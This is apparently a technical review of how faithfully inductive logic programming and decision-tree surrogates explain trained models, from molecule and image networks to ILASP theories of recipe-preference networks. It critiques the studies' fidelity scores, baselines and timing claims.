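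The 0.90 that Shakerin and Gupta call accuracy is probably fidelity, because their examples carry XGBoost's labels. Aleph's 0.84 on the original data is presumably ordinary accuracy, in which case the two numbers aren't comparable. Aleph's 0.87 is a fairer comparison because both learners had the same examples for that result.

The filtering may also have made the test easier. One of the heart disease rules applies to men whose blood pressure is in a certain high range. If XGBoost classifies such a man as healthy and LIME doesn't list blood pressure among the important features, his filtered record omits blood pressure. The rule then doesn't apply, and the program agrees with XGBoost. On his full record, the rule would apply and the program would disagree with XGBoost. Shakerin and Gupta appear to have filtered each dataset before splitting it into training and test rows, so the rules might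 score lower on complete records.

The heart disease program has six rules and one exception. With simplified names, the rule with the exception is

```
heart_disease(P) :- chest_pain(P, 4), male(P), not ab(P).
ab(P) :- major_vessels(P, 3).
```

Type 4 means the patient has no chest pain. Shakerin and Gupta explain the exception by saying that a higher number of vessels means less narrowing. A year later, *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2020) used the same data but took the opposite reading, that any number other than 0 is a sign of blockage. A fidelity test can't show which reading is correct, because renaming a predicate doesn't change the program's answers.

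The 2020 paper's algorithm, SHAP-FOIL, learns rules to explain support vector machines, whose decision boundary depends on a subset of the training cases called support vectors. It picks the support vector that is most similar to the largest number of cases. It then builds a rule from the features that contributed most to the model's output for that support vector, according to SHAP, which divides an output among the features. If the rule is accurate enough, the algorithm keeps it, sets aside the cases it covers and repeats the process.

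Shakerin and Gupta report that the programs have high fidelity on eight UCI datasets, measured by the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall). But on the heart disease dataset, the support vector machine has an F1 score of 0.80 and the rules have 0.88. If these scores measured agreement with the support vector machine, its own score would be 1, so they must compare both models with the true labels.

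The accuracies still limit the fidelity. Suppose the model is right on a share $a$ of test cases and the program is right on a share $b$ of the same cases. With two possible answers, the model and the program agree least when they are never wrong on the same case, and most when one's mistakes include all of the other's. Fidelity therefore lies between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the rules | Possible fidelity | Lines in the program |
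|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 84% | 83% | 67–99% | 22 |
| Breast cancer | 96% | 95% | 91–99% | 5 |
| E. coli | 96% | 89% | 85–93% | 8 |
| Kidney disease | 99% | 97% | 96–98% | 5 |
| Voting | 94% | 91% | 85–97% | 5 |
| Autism | 100% | 94% | 94% | 6 |
| Ionosphere | 94% | 90% | 84–96% | 14 |
| Heart disease | 80% | 90% | 70–90% | 6 |

Rounding could move these limits by about a percentage point. On heart disease, the rules are ten points more accurate than the model, so they must disagree with it on at least a tenth of patients. They may be good for diagnosis, but they are a mediocre description of the model. On the kidney and autism data, fidelity must have been high.

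Shakerin and Gupta write that SHAP-FOIL often produces ten times fewer rules than Aleph, but the largest difference in their table of program sizes is a factor of four. On the ionosphere data, SHAP-FOIL's program is one line longer than Aleph's.

LIME-FOLD would work on a neural network without changes, since LIME needs only the network's outputs. SHAP-FOIL depends on support vectors, which a network doesn't have, so it would have to be changed. SHAP-FOLD, which Shakerin introduced in 2019, looks for combinations of feature values that often occur together and have large SHAP values, so it could also be used on a network.

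Fidelity scores are harder to transfer from XGBoost to neural networks. XGBoost's trees normally split on one feature at a time, so the model's boundaries consist of thresholds on single features, which rules can copy. A network's boundary often depends on a weighted sum of features. Rules with single-feature thresholds can only approximate such a boundary in steps, and a close approximation may take many rules.

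### Molecules

Molecules don't fit naturally into a table because they have different numbers of atoms and bonds. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) turned each molecule into a row of yes/no features, such as whether it contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. A network that takes such features as input is called a deep relational machine.

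To generate a feature, the researchers picked a random molecule, constructed the most specific rule that covers it, and kept a random subset of that rule's conditions. They repeated this up to 10,000 times for each dataset, which gave the networks between about 2,000 and 7,000 inputs. The background knowledge included definitions of rings, alcohols, acids and other chemical groups.

Srinivasan and colleagues learned a separate rule for each test molecule instead of trying to copy the whole network. They argue that an exact copy might be as hard to read as the network, and that the available predicates might be inadequate for a close approximation. For each test molecule, they found the training molecules that differed from it in at most five features and recorded the network's output for each. They then searched for a combination of the test molecule's features that best separated the neighbours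 with the same output as the test molecule from the rest.

| Dataset | Neighbours per rule | Features in the rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenesis | 5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Scop | 8 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Amine | 9 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Toxic | 12 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Choline | 14 | 2 | 0.89 |
| DssTox (toxicity) | 19 | 3 | 0.87 |

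The numbers of neighbours and features are averages, rounded up. The scores measure agreement with a network, but on the same few molecules that the search used to choose the rule. A rule that disagrees with the network on 30% of similar molecules still has a 17% chance of matching it on five random ones. A molecule can have hundreds of features, so the search has hundreds of one-feature rules to choose from, and some bad ones will probably fit. If the network gives all the neighbours the same output, a rule with no conditions also has perfect fidelity. The lowest score is for the dataset with the most neighbours. When Srinivasan and colleagues allowed differences in up to ten features on the mutagenesis data, the average number of neighbours rose from 5 to 20 and fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

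In a second experiment, the researchers had a domain expert's ranking of the background predicates by relevance to each task, and they used it only to choose between explanations with equal fidelity. The ranking changed the choice for 82% of the mutagenesis molecules and 77% of the carcinogenesis ones. For most of these molecules, then, the neighbours did not determine a single explanation, because several fitted the network equally well.

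More neighbours would have helped, but they are hard to make because flipping some of the yes/no features at random may produce the description of a molecule that can't exist. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that nobody knew how well these networks would perform on inputs unlike their training data.

### Images

Most photographs aren't labeled with the objects in them, so someone has to supply the predicates before ILP can start. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2020), Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid took them from the hidden units of networks that distinguish normal faces from faces with rearranged parts. They trained small detectors to find eyes, noses and mouths from the activity of these units, and converted the positions into facts, such as that the nose is above the mouth. From these facts and the networks' outputs, Aleph learned a single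 rule for each network about the arrangement of a face. The rules agreed with the networks on more than 99% of test images.

The method needs the hidden units, so it no longer treats the network as an oracle. In return, the vocabulary contains only concepts that the network represents internally in some form, though it may not use them for its output. The detectors are also a new source of error. If one misses a nose, the program can disagree with the network even though the program's rule is right, and a fidelity score doesn't distinguish this from a bad rule.

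Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro, Gonçalves and Leite took a similar approach in *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (2022), using synthetic images of trains. They trained small networks to recognise human-defined concepts from the main network's activity, then learned a logical theory that used those concepts. Both tasks were artificial, with classes that could be defined in a few words. Ordinary photographs are a harder test, because the relevant concepts may have no agreed names.

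NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta introduced in 2023, uses the network's own units as predicates. For each image, it records which filters are strongly active in an image network's last layer of filters. FOLD-SE-M, a member of the FOLD family, learns rules from these yes/no values. A rule might at first be "the image is a kitchen if filter 12 is active and filter 40 is not". A separate algorithm then names each filter by comparing the image regions that activate it with labelled objects, so filter 12 might become `cabinet`.

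Fidelity scores for such a program test its rules over numbered filters, but not the filters' names. If filter 12 is named `cabinet` and also responds to wardrobes, the program's answers are unaffected, but a reader will misunderstand the rules that use that name.

NeSyFOLD's rules also replace the layers above the filters, producing a new classifier that shares most of its parts with the original network. In 2025, Padalkar and Gupta extended the approach to vision transformers, which have no comparable filters. They added a layer trained so that only a few of its units are active for any image, and learned rules from those units. The resulting classifier was about 5% more accurate than the standard transformer. By the same reasoning as for the support vector machines, it must disagree with that transformer on roughly 5% of images or more. The rules are useful to anyone who wants a readable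 classifier, but they don't describe the transformer they started from.

Work with ILASP and FastLAS is at an earlier stage. Dreossi's *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) outlines a project in which a network would detect features of bull sperm cells and ILP would explain how the cells are classified.

### Language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so no small program could describe all of its behaviour. Researchers have to choose a narrow question with few possible inputs. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023), Blum, Koudijs, Ozaki and Touileb studied gender using versions of BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in blanks. They gave the models sentences about a person's period of birth, birthplace and occupation with the pronoun missing.

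The model serves as a yes/no oracle. Each input combines an occupation, a period and place of birth, and a gender, and the answer is yes if the model ranks the pronoun matching that gender higher. If the learner finds the rule `nurse → woman`, the model ranked "she" higher for nurses in every case the learner tried, whatever the period and place of birth. Some of the extracted rules show gender bias about occupations.

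A single exception keeps a rule out of the Horn envelope. If a model chose "she" for nurses in 99 combinations of period and place and "he" in one, `nurse → woman` would not be in the envelope, although the bias would be almost as strong. The envelope could contain only narrower rules with extra conditions that exclude the exception. A learner that searches for counterexamples at random may miss the exception and keep the simple rule. The simple rule might be more useful for measuring bias, but its error rate then needs to be measured.

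Ozaki, Confalonieri, Guimarães and Imenes returned to decision trees in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024). They extracted trees from BERT-based models and also found occupational gender bias. They adapted the tree learner so that, under certain conditions, the tree comes with the same kind of fidelity guarantee that the sample-size formulas give. A tree can also put an exception on its own branch, so one unusual case doesn't remove the general pattern.

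### Would a decision tree do as well?

Decision-tree learners are fast and widely available, and each path through a tree is already a rule. A slower search for a logic program is worthwhile only if the program is more faithful to the network, shorter or able to express something a tree can't.

Few studies have compared the two on the same network, and Persia and Ozaki's comparison left open which was more faithful. The NeSyFOLD paper compares its system with ERIC, which extracts rules from a network's filters with an algorithm similar to a decision-tree learner. It reports that NeSyFOLD produced smaller rule sets with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. This is evidence for rules with exceptions, but NeSyFOLD learns its rules with FOLD-SE-M, a greedy learner, so the result doesn't show that the exhaustive searches of ILASP or Popper would be worth the extra computation.

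One argument for ILP is that users can supply background knowledge. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) show in *REASONX* that users can add some of this knowledge to a decision tree too. Their tool stores each path of a tree fitted to a model's outputs as a list of linear constraints. Users add their own constraints and ask questions, which a constraint logic program answers.

In one demonstration, the tree predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a 19-year-old with no capital gains, the researchers kept the age fixed and asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. The answer was a capital gain just above $5,119. Users can also leave features unspecified, or ask for a change that would alter the outputs of two models at once.

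These answers describe the tree, so how accurately they describe the model depends on the tree's fidelity. State and colleagues measured fidelity for XGBoost on five datasets about income and credit. Each tree had a depth of three, so it gave at most eight rules with three conditions each. They compared the global trees with the model on held-out data, and the local trees with the model near a single input.

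| Dataset | Most common true label | Fidelity, global tree | Fidelity, local trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 76% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| South German credit | 70% | 76.7% | 95.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93% | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Credit card default | 78% | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| Australian credit | 56% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A tree with no splits would match XGBoost as often as XGBoost gives its most common output, and the column of true labels is a rough guide to that figure. Compared with this baseline, eight rules describe the model well on the Australian data and poorly on the German data. The 98.3% fidelity is less impressive than it looks, because 93% of the people in that dataset belong to one class. Fidelity on the same dataset was 87.4% near individual inputs, where the outputs may be more evenly divided.

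Local fidelity can also be misleadingly high. For 35% of inputs in the German data, the tool found no way to change the output. State and colleagues attribute such failures to sampling so close to the input that the model's output never changes, which makes perfect fidelity trivial to achieve.

Deeper trees are more faithful but harder to read. On the Adult data, raising the depth from three to five increased fidelity from 92.1% to 94.8%, while the maximum number of rules rose from 8 to 32. The researchers also trained a neural network on this data, but it was less accurate than XGBoost (81.4% against 85.1%), and they fitted the surrogate to XGBoost instead. Their code shows how to fit a tree to a network, but all the fidelity scores are for XGBoost.

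To check an answer, the tool samples up to 10,000 points from the region the answer describes and runs the original model on them. In one example, the model gave the output the tree predicted for 99.8% of the points. ILP systems could use the same test, since it needs only a rule and an oracle. However, the sampling is uniform, so many of the points may be unrealistic, as with Trepan's artificial inputs.

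State and colleagues also compared the tree with Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators that queries the model repeatedly to find a rule for one input. On the Adult data, with a required precision of 95%, the depth-three tree's rules averaged 97.9% precision and Anchors' rules averaged 93.0%. But the tree produced an acceptable rule for only 70% of inputs, while Anchors always returned a rule. The tree's few rules have to cover all inputs, whereas Anchors runs a new search for each one. Anchors isn't an ILP system, but a learner like Aleph has the same advantage when it builds a rule around one seed example.

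The best case for ILP concerns inputs with parts. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate their method with a well-known puzzle about trains, in which one rule might be

```
east(T) :- has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C).
```

They split this into two yes/no features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", and incorrectly write that the rule can be restated as the combination of both. The variable `C` in the original rule makes both conditions refer to the same car. A train with a short open car and a long closed car has both features, but no car that is both short and closed.

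A tree that has only these two features can't express the rule either. Somebody would have to add "has a short closed car" as a third feature. If cars have ten yes/no properties, there are 45 pairs of properties and 120 triples, before counting relations between cars. An ILP system can construct the combinations it needs during the search.

Variables in a logic program can make an explanation easier to inspect. *HyDI* (2026) combines a graph network, which processes atoms and the bonds between them, with rules that Popper learns for classes of molecules such as pyrazoles. The rules form a second classifier and aren't meant to copy the network. Their variables stand for atoms, so software can trace which atoms in a molecule satisfied a rule. Popper searches for each program for up to 60 seconds, and a program can have at most two rules with up to eight conditions each.

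Relational rules help less if the network receives a table. A deep relational machine's output depends only on its yes/no features, so a sufficiently deep tree over the same features can match it exactly. The researchers already captured the relations when they generated those features. Relational rules also help less with credit records and most other tables with fixed columns. For such data, a tree is the sensible first choice, and a logic program is preferable only if it is shorter at the same fidelity.

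The form of the surrogate also matters for rankings. A tree that takes two items and predicts which one a network ranks higher can produce a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A program of weak constraints avoids such cycles because it assigns penalties to each item separately. If the network's own rankings contain a cycle, the program will be easier to understand than the network but can't match it completely.

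## Fidelity measured on networks that predict food preferences

ILASP can learn a person's preferences from their answers, and its accuracy on this task is a useful comparison for results on networks. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, used a survey in which 60 people each compared ten cars, two at a time. ILASP learned a set of weak constraints for each person from four attributes of the cars, such as body type and engine size, and predicted 88.0% of the held-out comparisons correctly. In an earlier study of the same survey, Aleph, which learns rules but not weak constraints, predicted 72.9% correctly.

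Law and colleagues point out that some of the held-out comparisons were too easy, because if someone prefers car A to B and B to C, the answer for A and C follows. They therefore ran a harder test that held out every comparison involving one car, and accuracy fell only to 86.3%. On a survey about sushi, which they tested only in the easier way, ILASP reached 84%.

In 2020, D'Asaro and others switched from studying people to studying models, using ILASP to explain support vector machines trained on preference data. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning*, extended the method to neural networks and to recipes, which have many more features than the cars. In 2026, Fossemò and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on the same recipes and added explanations of single comparisons and a check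 against people's stated tastes.

### Recipes, people and labels

The researchers took the 100 recipes with the most votes from GialloZafferano, a popular Italian cookery website, excluding sweets and pastries. They sorted the 277 ingredients in these recipes into 36 classes and 12 broader groups. Spaghetti, for example, is in the class "dry pasta" and the group "pasta".

Each of 54 people filled in one of ten questionnaires about 21 recipes. The survey software couldn't sort more than ten items at once, so people sorted three lists of ten, and any two lists had three recipes in common. The researchers turned the lists into a label for each of the 210 pairs of recipes:

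- If one recipe ranks above the other in every list that contains both, the person prefers it.
- If two lists disagree, the pair is "uncertain".
- If no list contains both recipes, a chain can settle the pair. Someone who ranks A above B in one list and B above C in another prefers A to C.
- If there is no chain, or if chains conflict, the pair is "uncertain".

On average, 17.44% of a person's pairs were uncertain, or about 37 of the 210. Only nine pairs appear in two lists, so at most nine can be uncertain because the person contradicted themselves. The rest, at least 28 or so, must come from the 84 pairs that the person never saw in the same list. "Uncertain" therefore usually means that the survey didn't show which recipe the person preferred, rather than that the person liked both equally.

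### The networks

The researchers trained a separate network for each person on 157 of that person's recipe pairs. Each network takes the features of two recipes and outputs one of the three labels, using two hidden layers of 64 units. On the other 53 pairs, the networks averaged 82.72% accuracy. In the 2022 comparison, support vector machines reached 76.54% and a nearest-neighbour method 73.63%.

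Law and colleagues' objection about cars applies here too. The 53 test pairs involve the same 21 recipes as the training pairs, and the researchers derived many of the labels from chains, so the training pairs often imply the test answers. The 82.72% is therefore weak evidence about recipes that the person never ranked. Yet most of the researchers' questions to the networks involved such recipes, because they sampled from all 100. The chance that the person ranked both recipes in a random pair is only about 4%.

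ILASP took too long to run on all 54 networks, so the researchers used only the ten most accurate. The results may not hold for the other 44, because people whose choices are easy for a network to predict may also have tastes that are easy to write down as rules.

ILASP also received less detailed descriptions of the recipes than the networks did. The networks' inputs came from the 36 ingredient classes, which separate beef from pork, while ILASP received only the 12 groups, which count both as meat. If a network ranks a pork recipe above an otherwise identical beef recipe, every theory in ILASP's language ranks the two equally and so gets the comparison wrong.

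### From answers to a theory

With most features left out and the numbers unscaled, one of the network's answers might look like this in the input to ILASP:

```
#pos(carbonara, {}, {}, {category(3). value(cost, 2).
                         value(difficulty, 2). value(prepTime, 25).}).
#pos(minestrone, {}, {}, {category(3). value(cost, 1).
                          value(difficulty, 1). value(prepTime, 60).}).
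#brave_ordering(o1@1, carbonara, minestrone, <).
```

The sign `<` compares costs, so the last line means that carbonara should have a lower cost than minestrone, because the network predicts a preference for carbonara. If the network's output is "uncertain", the sign is `=`. The 1 after `o1@` is the penalty for a theory that gets this comparison wrong.

Fossemò and colleagues give a typical theory for a whole network. Sorted by priority, it is

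```
:~ value(dairies, V), category(3). [V@5]
:~ value(stewing, V). [V@4]
:~ value(difficulty, V). [-V@3]
:~ value(meat, V). [-V@2]
:~ value(vegetables, V). [-V@1]
```

Category 3 is first courses. The theory chooses the recipe with less dairy, but counts dairy only in first courses. It breaks ties by choosing the recipe with less stewing, then the more difficult one, then the one with more meat, then the one with more vegetables. Carbonara is a first course made with cheese, so it ranks below every dairy-free recipe. It also ranks below a cheese-filled starter, because the theory does not count dairy in starters.

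A theory this short is easy to read, but a reader who doesn't know how the recipes were encoded can still misinterpret it. The 2022 paper translates the constraint `:~ value(oven, V). [-1@4]`, from another theory, to mean that the person likes recipes prepared in the oven. With the 2026 encoding, this constraint would have no effect, because every recipe appears to list a value for `oven`, even if it is 0. The translation is right only if recipes that don't use the oven have no `value(oven, V)` fact. That was probably true in 2022, since ILASP prefers shorter theories and would normally leave out a constraint that has no effect.

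### One theory for all recipes

To explain a network globally, ILASP learned from 45, 105 or 190 of the network's predictions. The researchers compared each theory with its network on 105 other pairs. The table shows averages over the ten networks when ILASP had all its features available.

| Training pairs | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Constraints per theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 66.60% | 37.74% | 42.62% | 3.5 |
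| 105 | 71.62% | 41.39% | 42.11% | 5.0 |
| 190 | 64.95% | 35.81% | 35.47% | 5.0 |

For each label, recall is the share of the network's uses of that label that the theory reproduces, and precision is the share of the theory's uses that match the network. The figures in the table are probably unweighted averages over the three labels, since weighting each label by how often the network uses it would make recall identical to fidelity.

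Precision and recall are low partly because the theories seldom answer "uncertain". Fossemò and colleagues explained in 2022 that a theory gives that answer only if two recipes have exactly the same cost at every level. A theory of weak constraints can't treat a small difference in cost as a tie. If two random recipes had the same cost at any one level half the time, and the levels were independent, they would have the same cost at all five levels only 3% of the time.

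A trial in the 2026 paper fits this explanation. With a reduced set of features, raising the `#maxp` setting from 1 to 5, which allows more priority levels, increased fidelity by 11 to 13 percentage points, but precision and recall generally fell by 2 to 9 points. Extra levels break ties, so a theory agrees with the network more often on the many pairs where the network predicts a preference, though less often on the few where it predicts none.

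ILASP can learn ties that come from equal costs. In a 2018 experiment, Law and colleagues chose weak constraints about journeys and used them to generate examples, half of which were ties. ILASP's average accuracy was above 90% even when they mislabelled a fifth of the examples.

The "uncertain" pairs in the recipe data don't behave like equal costs. Suppose someone ranks lasagne first and carbonara second in one list and roast lamb first in another, and each of these recipes is in only one list. Nothing outranks lasagne or lamb, and only lasagne outranks carbonara, so no chain connects the lamb with either pasta dish. The lamb's pairs with lasagne and carbonara are both "uncertain", but the person prefers lasagne to carbonara. If a theory of weak constraints gives the lamb the same cost as each pasta dish, the pasta dishes must also have the same cost as each other. Every such theory gets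 at least one of the three pairs wrong, so none can completely match a network that has learned all three labels correctly.

Missed ties can't account for all of the low recall, though. Suppose the networks answered "uncertain" for 17.44% of the test pairs and split the rest equally between the other two labels, and the theories missed every tie. To reach a fidelity of 64.95%, the theories would have to be right on about 79% of the other pairs, which would give an average recall of about 52%. The reported recall at that fidelity is 35.47%.

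### How well would a constant answer do?

Such a low recall beside such a high fidelity suggests that the networks gave one label much more often than the others. If recall is a plain average, the recalls of the three labels add up to 3 × 0.3547, or about 1.064. Fidelity is also an average of these three recalls, but it weights each label by how common it is. For a given total, it is highest if the most common label has a recall of 1 and a single other label has the remaining 0.064. If $p$ is the share of the most common label, then

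$$0.6495 \le p + 0.064\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge 0.625.$$

Giving that one label for every pair would match the networks on at least 62.5% of pairs. This bound is approximate because the reported figures are averages over ten networks that may differ from one another. The researchers used the same test pairs for all three sample sizes, so the comparison applies to the whole table. ILASP's lead over a constant answer was at most about 4 points with 45 training pairs, 9 with 105 and 2 with 190. A constant answer always has an average recall of 33.3%, about 2 points below ILASP's recall with 190 pairs.

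Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 paper reports how well a constant answer would do. The researchers mention the imbalance but attribute it to the rarity of "uncertain". They propose, as future work, sampling pairs so that the network's labels are balanced, which would make the fidelity figures much easier to interpret.

The order of the recipes within each pair may have contributed to the skew. The *Italian gastronomic recipes dataset* (2022), which contains the survey answers, lists each pair in only one order. If the more popular recipe tends to come first, "first preferred" will be the most common label, and a network trained on these pairs could learn to favour whichever recipe comes first. A theory of weak constraints can't reproduce this bias, because it calculates a penalty for each recipe separately, so swapping the recipes always swaps its answer.

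Running the network on each pair in both orders would check for this. If the network reverses its answer whenever the recipes are swapped, a constant answer of "first preferred" can score at most 50% on the doubled sample. If it doesn't, the number of inconsistent pairs measures how much disagreement no theory of this kind could avoid. Neither paper reports such a test.

### Chance and the drop at 190 pairs

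Even without these problems, 105 test pairs allow only a rough estimate of fidelity. If a theory matches its network on 70% of 105 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Averaging over ten networks would reduce the margin to about 3 points if the ten tests were independent.

The test pairs may not be independent. The sizes 45, 105 and 190 are exactly the numbers of pairs among 10, 15 and 20 recipes, and the 2022 paper describes sampling recipes first and then building pairs from them. If the test set was built this way, it contains only 15 recipes, each appearing in 14 of the 105 pairs. If all ten networks received the same 15 recipes, an unrepresentative choice would affect every result in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove the error. The difference between 66.60% and 64.95% could easily be due to chance.

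The fall from 71.62% to 64.95% is more surprising, because more examples should normally help. Fossemò and colleagues looked for a cause using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two collections of data are. The sample of 105 pairs resembled the networks' own training data more closely than the sample of 190 did. They suggest that the networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar pairs, so ILASP has less consistent answers to learn from. They consider the difference between the samples a coincidence.

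The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A faithful theory copies the network's mistakes, so mistakes alone don't reduce fidelity. To reduce it, the unfamiliar answers would also have to be irregular or follow a pattern unlike the one in the test pairs. The researchers seem to have drawn only one sample of each size, so the effect of a larger sample can't be distinguished from that of an unlucky one. Distinguishing them would require several samples of each size, especially since chance could have a large effect with so few recipes in each.

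In 2022, Fossemò and colleagues reported fidelities between 62.67% and 72.09%, all from runs that used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress or select the features. They wrote that they "haven't obtained very good results" in matching the networks, although they called the results encouraging in their conclusion. In 2026, with global results in a similar range, they concluded that ILASP can make the networks transparent with a fidelity of about 70%. The more cautious assessment from 2022 fits the global results better, given how well a constant answer might do.

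### One theory for each comparison

For local explanations, the researchers chose 100 comparisons for each network. They made many copies of each comparison, added random noise to the features of both recipes, and ran the network on the copies. ILASP learned a theory from the copies, and the researchers tested it on the original comparison. They had standardised the features, so noise of size 1 is about as large as the typical variation between recipes, and noise of 0.001 is a thousandth of that.

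The table gives the results for 105 copies per comparison. These runs used a reduced set of 15 features.

| Size of the noise | Fidelity | Recall | Constraints per theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.82% | 36.60% | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | 86.09% | 67.02% | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 96.77% | 66.05% | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 98.06% | 68.43% | 1.00 |

With all features available and noise of 0.1, fidelity was 79.89%.

Each row is based on about 1,000 comparisons, so chance is a much smaller problem here than in the global test. The rise in fidelity is almost certainly real, but as with State and colleagues' local trees, it could occur simply because samples very close to the original usually all get the same label. Fossemò and colleagues report that over 90% of a training set can have one label when the noise is 0.001. Predicting the most common label among the samples would then match the network's answer for the original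 nearly every time, without using a theory.

The number of copies made almost no difference either. With noise of 0.001, fidelity was 97.97% for 45 copies, 98.06% for 105 and 98.03% for 190. If ILASP had been learning a complicated pattern, more examples should have improved fidelity.

The researchers also tested each theory on only one comparison, at the exact centre of the noisy copies it had learned from. A local explanation should match the network throughout a region, which a single test at the centre doesn't measure. They could have made a second batch of noisy copies for each comparison and counted how often the theory and the network agreed on them.

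A theory can have high fidelity at the centre without mentioning any feature that the network uses. Suppose a network prefers a meat stew to a vegetable soup. With noise of 0.001, the stew has more meat, fewer vegetables and a longer cooking time than the soup in every copy. ILASP can therefore learn a theory that rewards meat, one that penalises vegetables or one that rewards long cooking. Each has one constraint and fits all the copies, so ILASP's search does not favour the correct theory. All three would pass the test even if the network responded to price.

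Larger noise helps distinguish these theories, because in some copies the soup has more meat than the stew. A theory that rewards meat then fits only if meat affects the network's predictions. But when the noise is as large as the natural variation, fidelity falls to 65.82%, which is no better than the single theory for all recipes. The researchers chose noise of 0.1 as the best compromise, and the 86.09% fidelity at that level is probably the most informative of the local results. The paper doesn't give the mix of labels at that noise level, so we don't know how much of that fidelity a constant answer would have achieved.

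The recall figures suggest that ties remain a problem. A theory that always matches the network on two labels and never on the third has an average recall of 66.7%, and the three lower rows of the table are all close to that. In the last row, where fidelity is 98.06%, the simplest explanation is that ILASP matched nearly all of the clear preferences and missed nearly all of the few "uncertain" answers.

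There were few such answers partly because the scores leave out the 5–10% of comparisons for which ILASP returned an empty theory, mostly where the network was uncertain. The researchers excluded these because they were unsure how to test an empty theory. But an empty theory gives the answer "uncertain" for every pair, so it can be scored like any other. If a tenth of the theories were empty, including them could change the 98.06% to anything from 88% (if all the empty theories were wrong) to just over 98% (if all were right). They would often have been right, though an empty theory doesn't show what would change the network's answer.

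### Comparing theories with stated tastes

The survey also asked people to rate ingredients and preparations from 1 to 10, and Fossemò and colleagues used these ratings for a second kind of score. For each learned theory, they built a reference theory from the same features, using the person's ratings to set the direction and priority of each constraint. The score is the share of test pairs on which the two theories give the same answer.

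In their example, ILASP has learned a theory with one constraint, which penalises browning:

```
:~ value(browning, V). [V@1]
```

Suppose the person rated browning 3 out of 10. The reference theory then also penalises browning, but at level 2. If one recipe has browning at 3 and another has it at 1, both theories rank the recipe with less browning higher. The difference in level has no effect because there is only one constraint. If the person had instead rated browning 7, the reference theory would reward it and rank the other recipe higher, so the two theories would disagree.

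The researchers' formula turns ratings into constraints as follows.

| Rating | Direction | Priority level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | penalise | 4 |
| 3 | penalise | 2 |
| 4 | penalise | 1 |
| 5 | reward | 1 |
| 7 | reward | 3 |
| 10 | reward | 6 |

The paper's worked example converts a rating of 7 to level 2, but the formula gives 3. A rating of 10 produces level 6, although the researchers intended to use only levels 1 to 5. The formula also ranks strong likes above strong dislikes. If someone rates pasta 10 and seafood 1, the reference theory always ranks the recipe with more pasta higher, even if that recipe is full of seafood the person would refuse to eat. The researchers acknowledge that other conversions are possible.

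| Kind of theory | Fidelity | Agreement with stated tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Global, 45 pairs | 66.60% | 58.79% |
| Global, 105 pairs | 71.62% | 57.90% |
| Global, 190 pairs | 64.95% | 65.78% |
| Local, noise 0.1 | 86.09% | 64.05% |
| Local, noise 0.001 | 98.06% | 58.09% |

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Among the global theories, those learned from 190 pairs match the networks least and people's stated tastes most. A theory may disagree with the ratings because the network learned the person's taste wrongly, because the theory describes the network wrongly, or because the person dislikes browning in general but enjoys the browned dishes in the survey. If the network is wrong about the person's taste, a faithful theory should disagree with the ratings too.

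The score can't show whether a theory uses the right features, since the reference theory copies its features from the learned one. Suppose a person mildly dislikes browning and cares far more about pasta. A theory that only penalises browning agrees perfectly with its reference theory, even though it omits pasta.

The taste score is more informative for the local theories learned with the least noise, which have one constraint on average. If the learned theory and the reference theory both use a single feature, they can disagree only if one rewards it and the other penalises it. The 58.09% agreement therefore implies that roughly 42% of these theories went against the person's own rating of the feature they mention. The networks' mistakes may explain some of these reversals, but one would also expect this many if ILASP often picks a feature that merely happens to differ between the two recipes.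 Fossemò and colleagues likewise suggest that the theories may be overfitting when the noise is very small.

Asking people about the theories themselves would be more direct, and the researchers appear to have done so. The *Italian gastronomic recipes dataset* includes answers to a follow-up survey built from the global and local theories that ILASP learned for individual participants, but the 2026 paper does not report the survey's results.

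## How learning time grows in measured runs

The recipe study used small samples because ILASP's search is slow. Fossemò and colleagues timed it on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. With all its features available, ILASP took an average of 72 seconds to learn a global theory from 45 of a network's answers, 6,102 seconds (1.7 hours) from 105, and 22,211 seconds (6.2 hours) from 190. They call this growth exponential.

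### Is the growth exponential?

No single exponential fits all three measured times. In exponential growth, each extra comparison multiplies the time by the same factor, but here the time doubled about every nine comparisons between 45 and 105 (an 84-fold rise) and only about every 46 between 105 and 190 (a 3.6-fold rise). Had the first rate continued, learning from 190 comparisons would have taken 38 days.

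An alternative is a power law, in which the time is proportional to $N^k$ for $N$ comparisons, so doubling the number of comparisons always multiplies the time by $2^k$. One can test either curve by drawing it through the first and last times and checking how close it comes to the middle one. In a second set of runs in the table, ILASP received only 15 selected features and took 64, 971 and 6,802 seconds.

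| Features | Measured time, 105 comparisons | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,102 s | 773 s | 2,100 s |
| 15 selected | 971 s | 440 s | 994 s |

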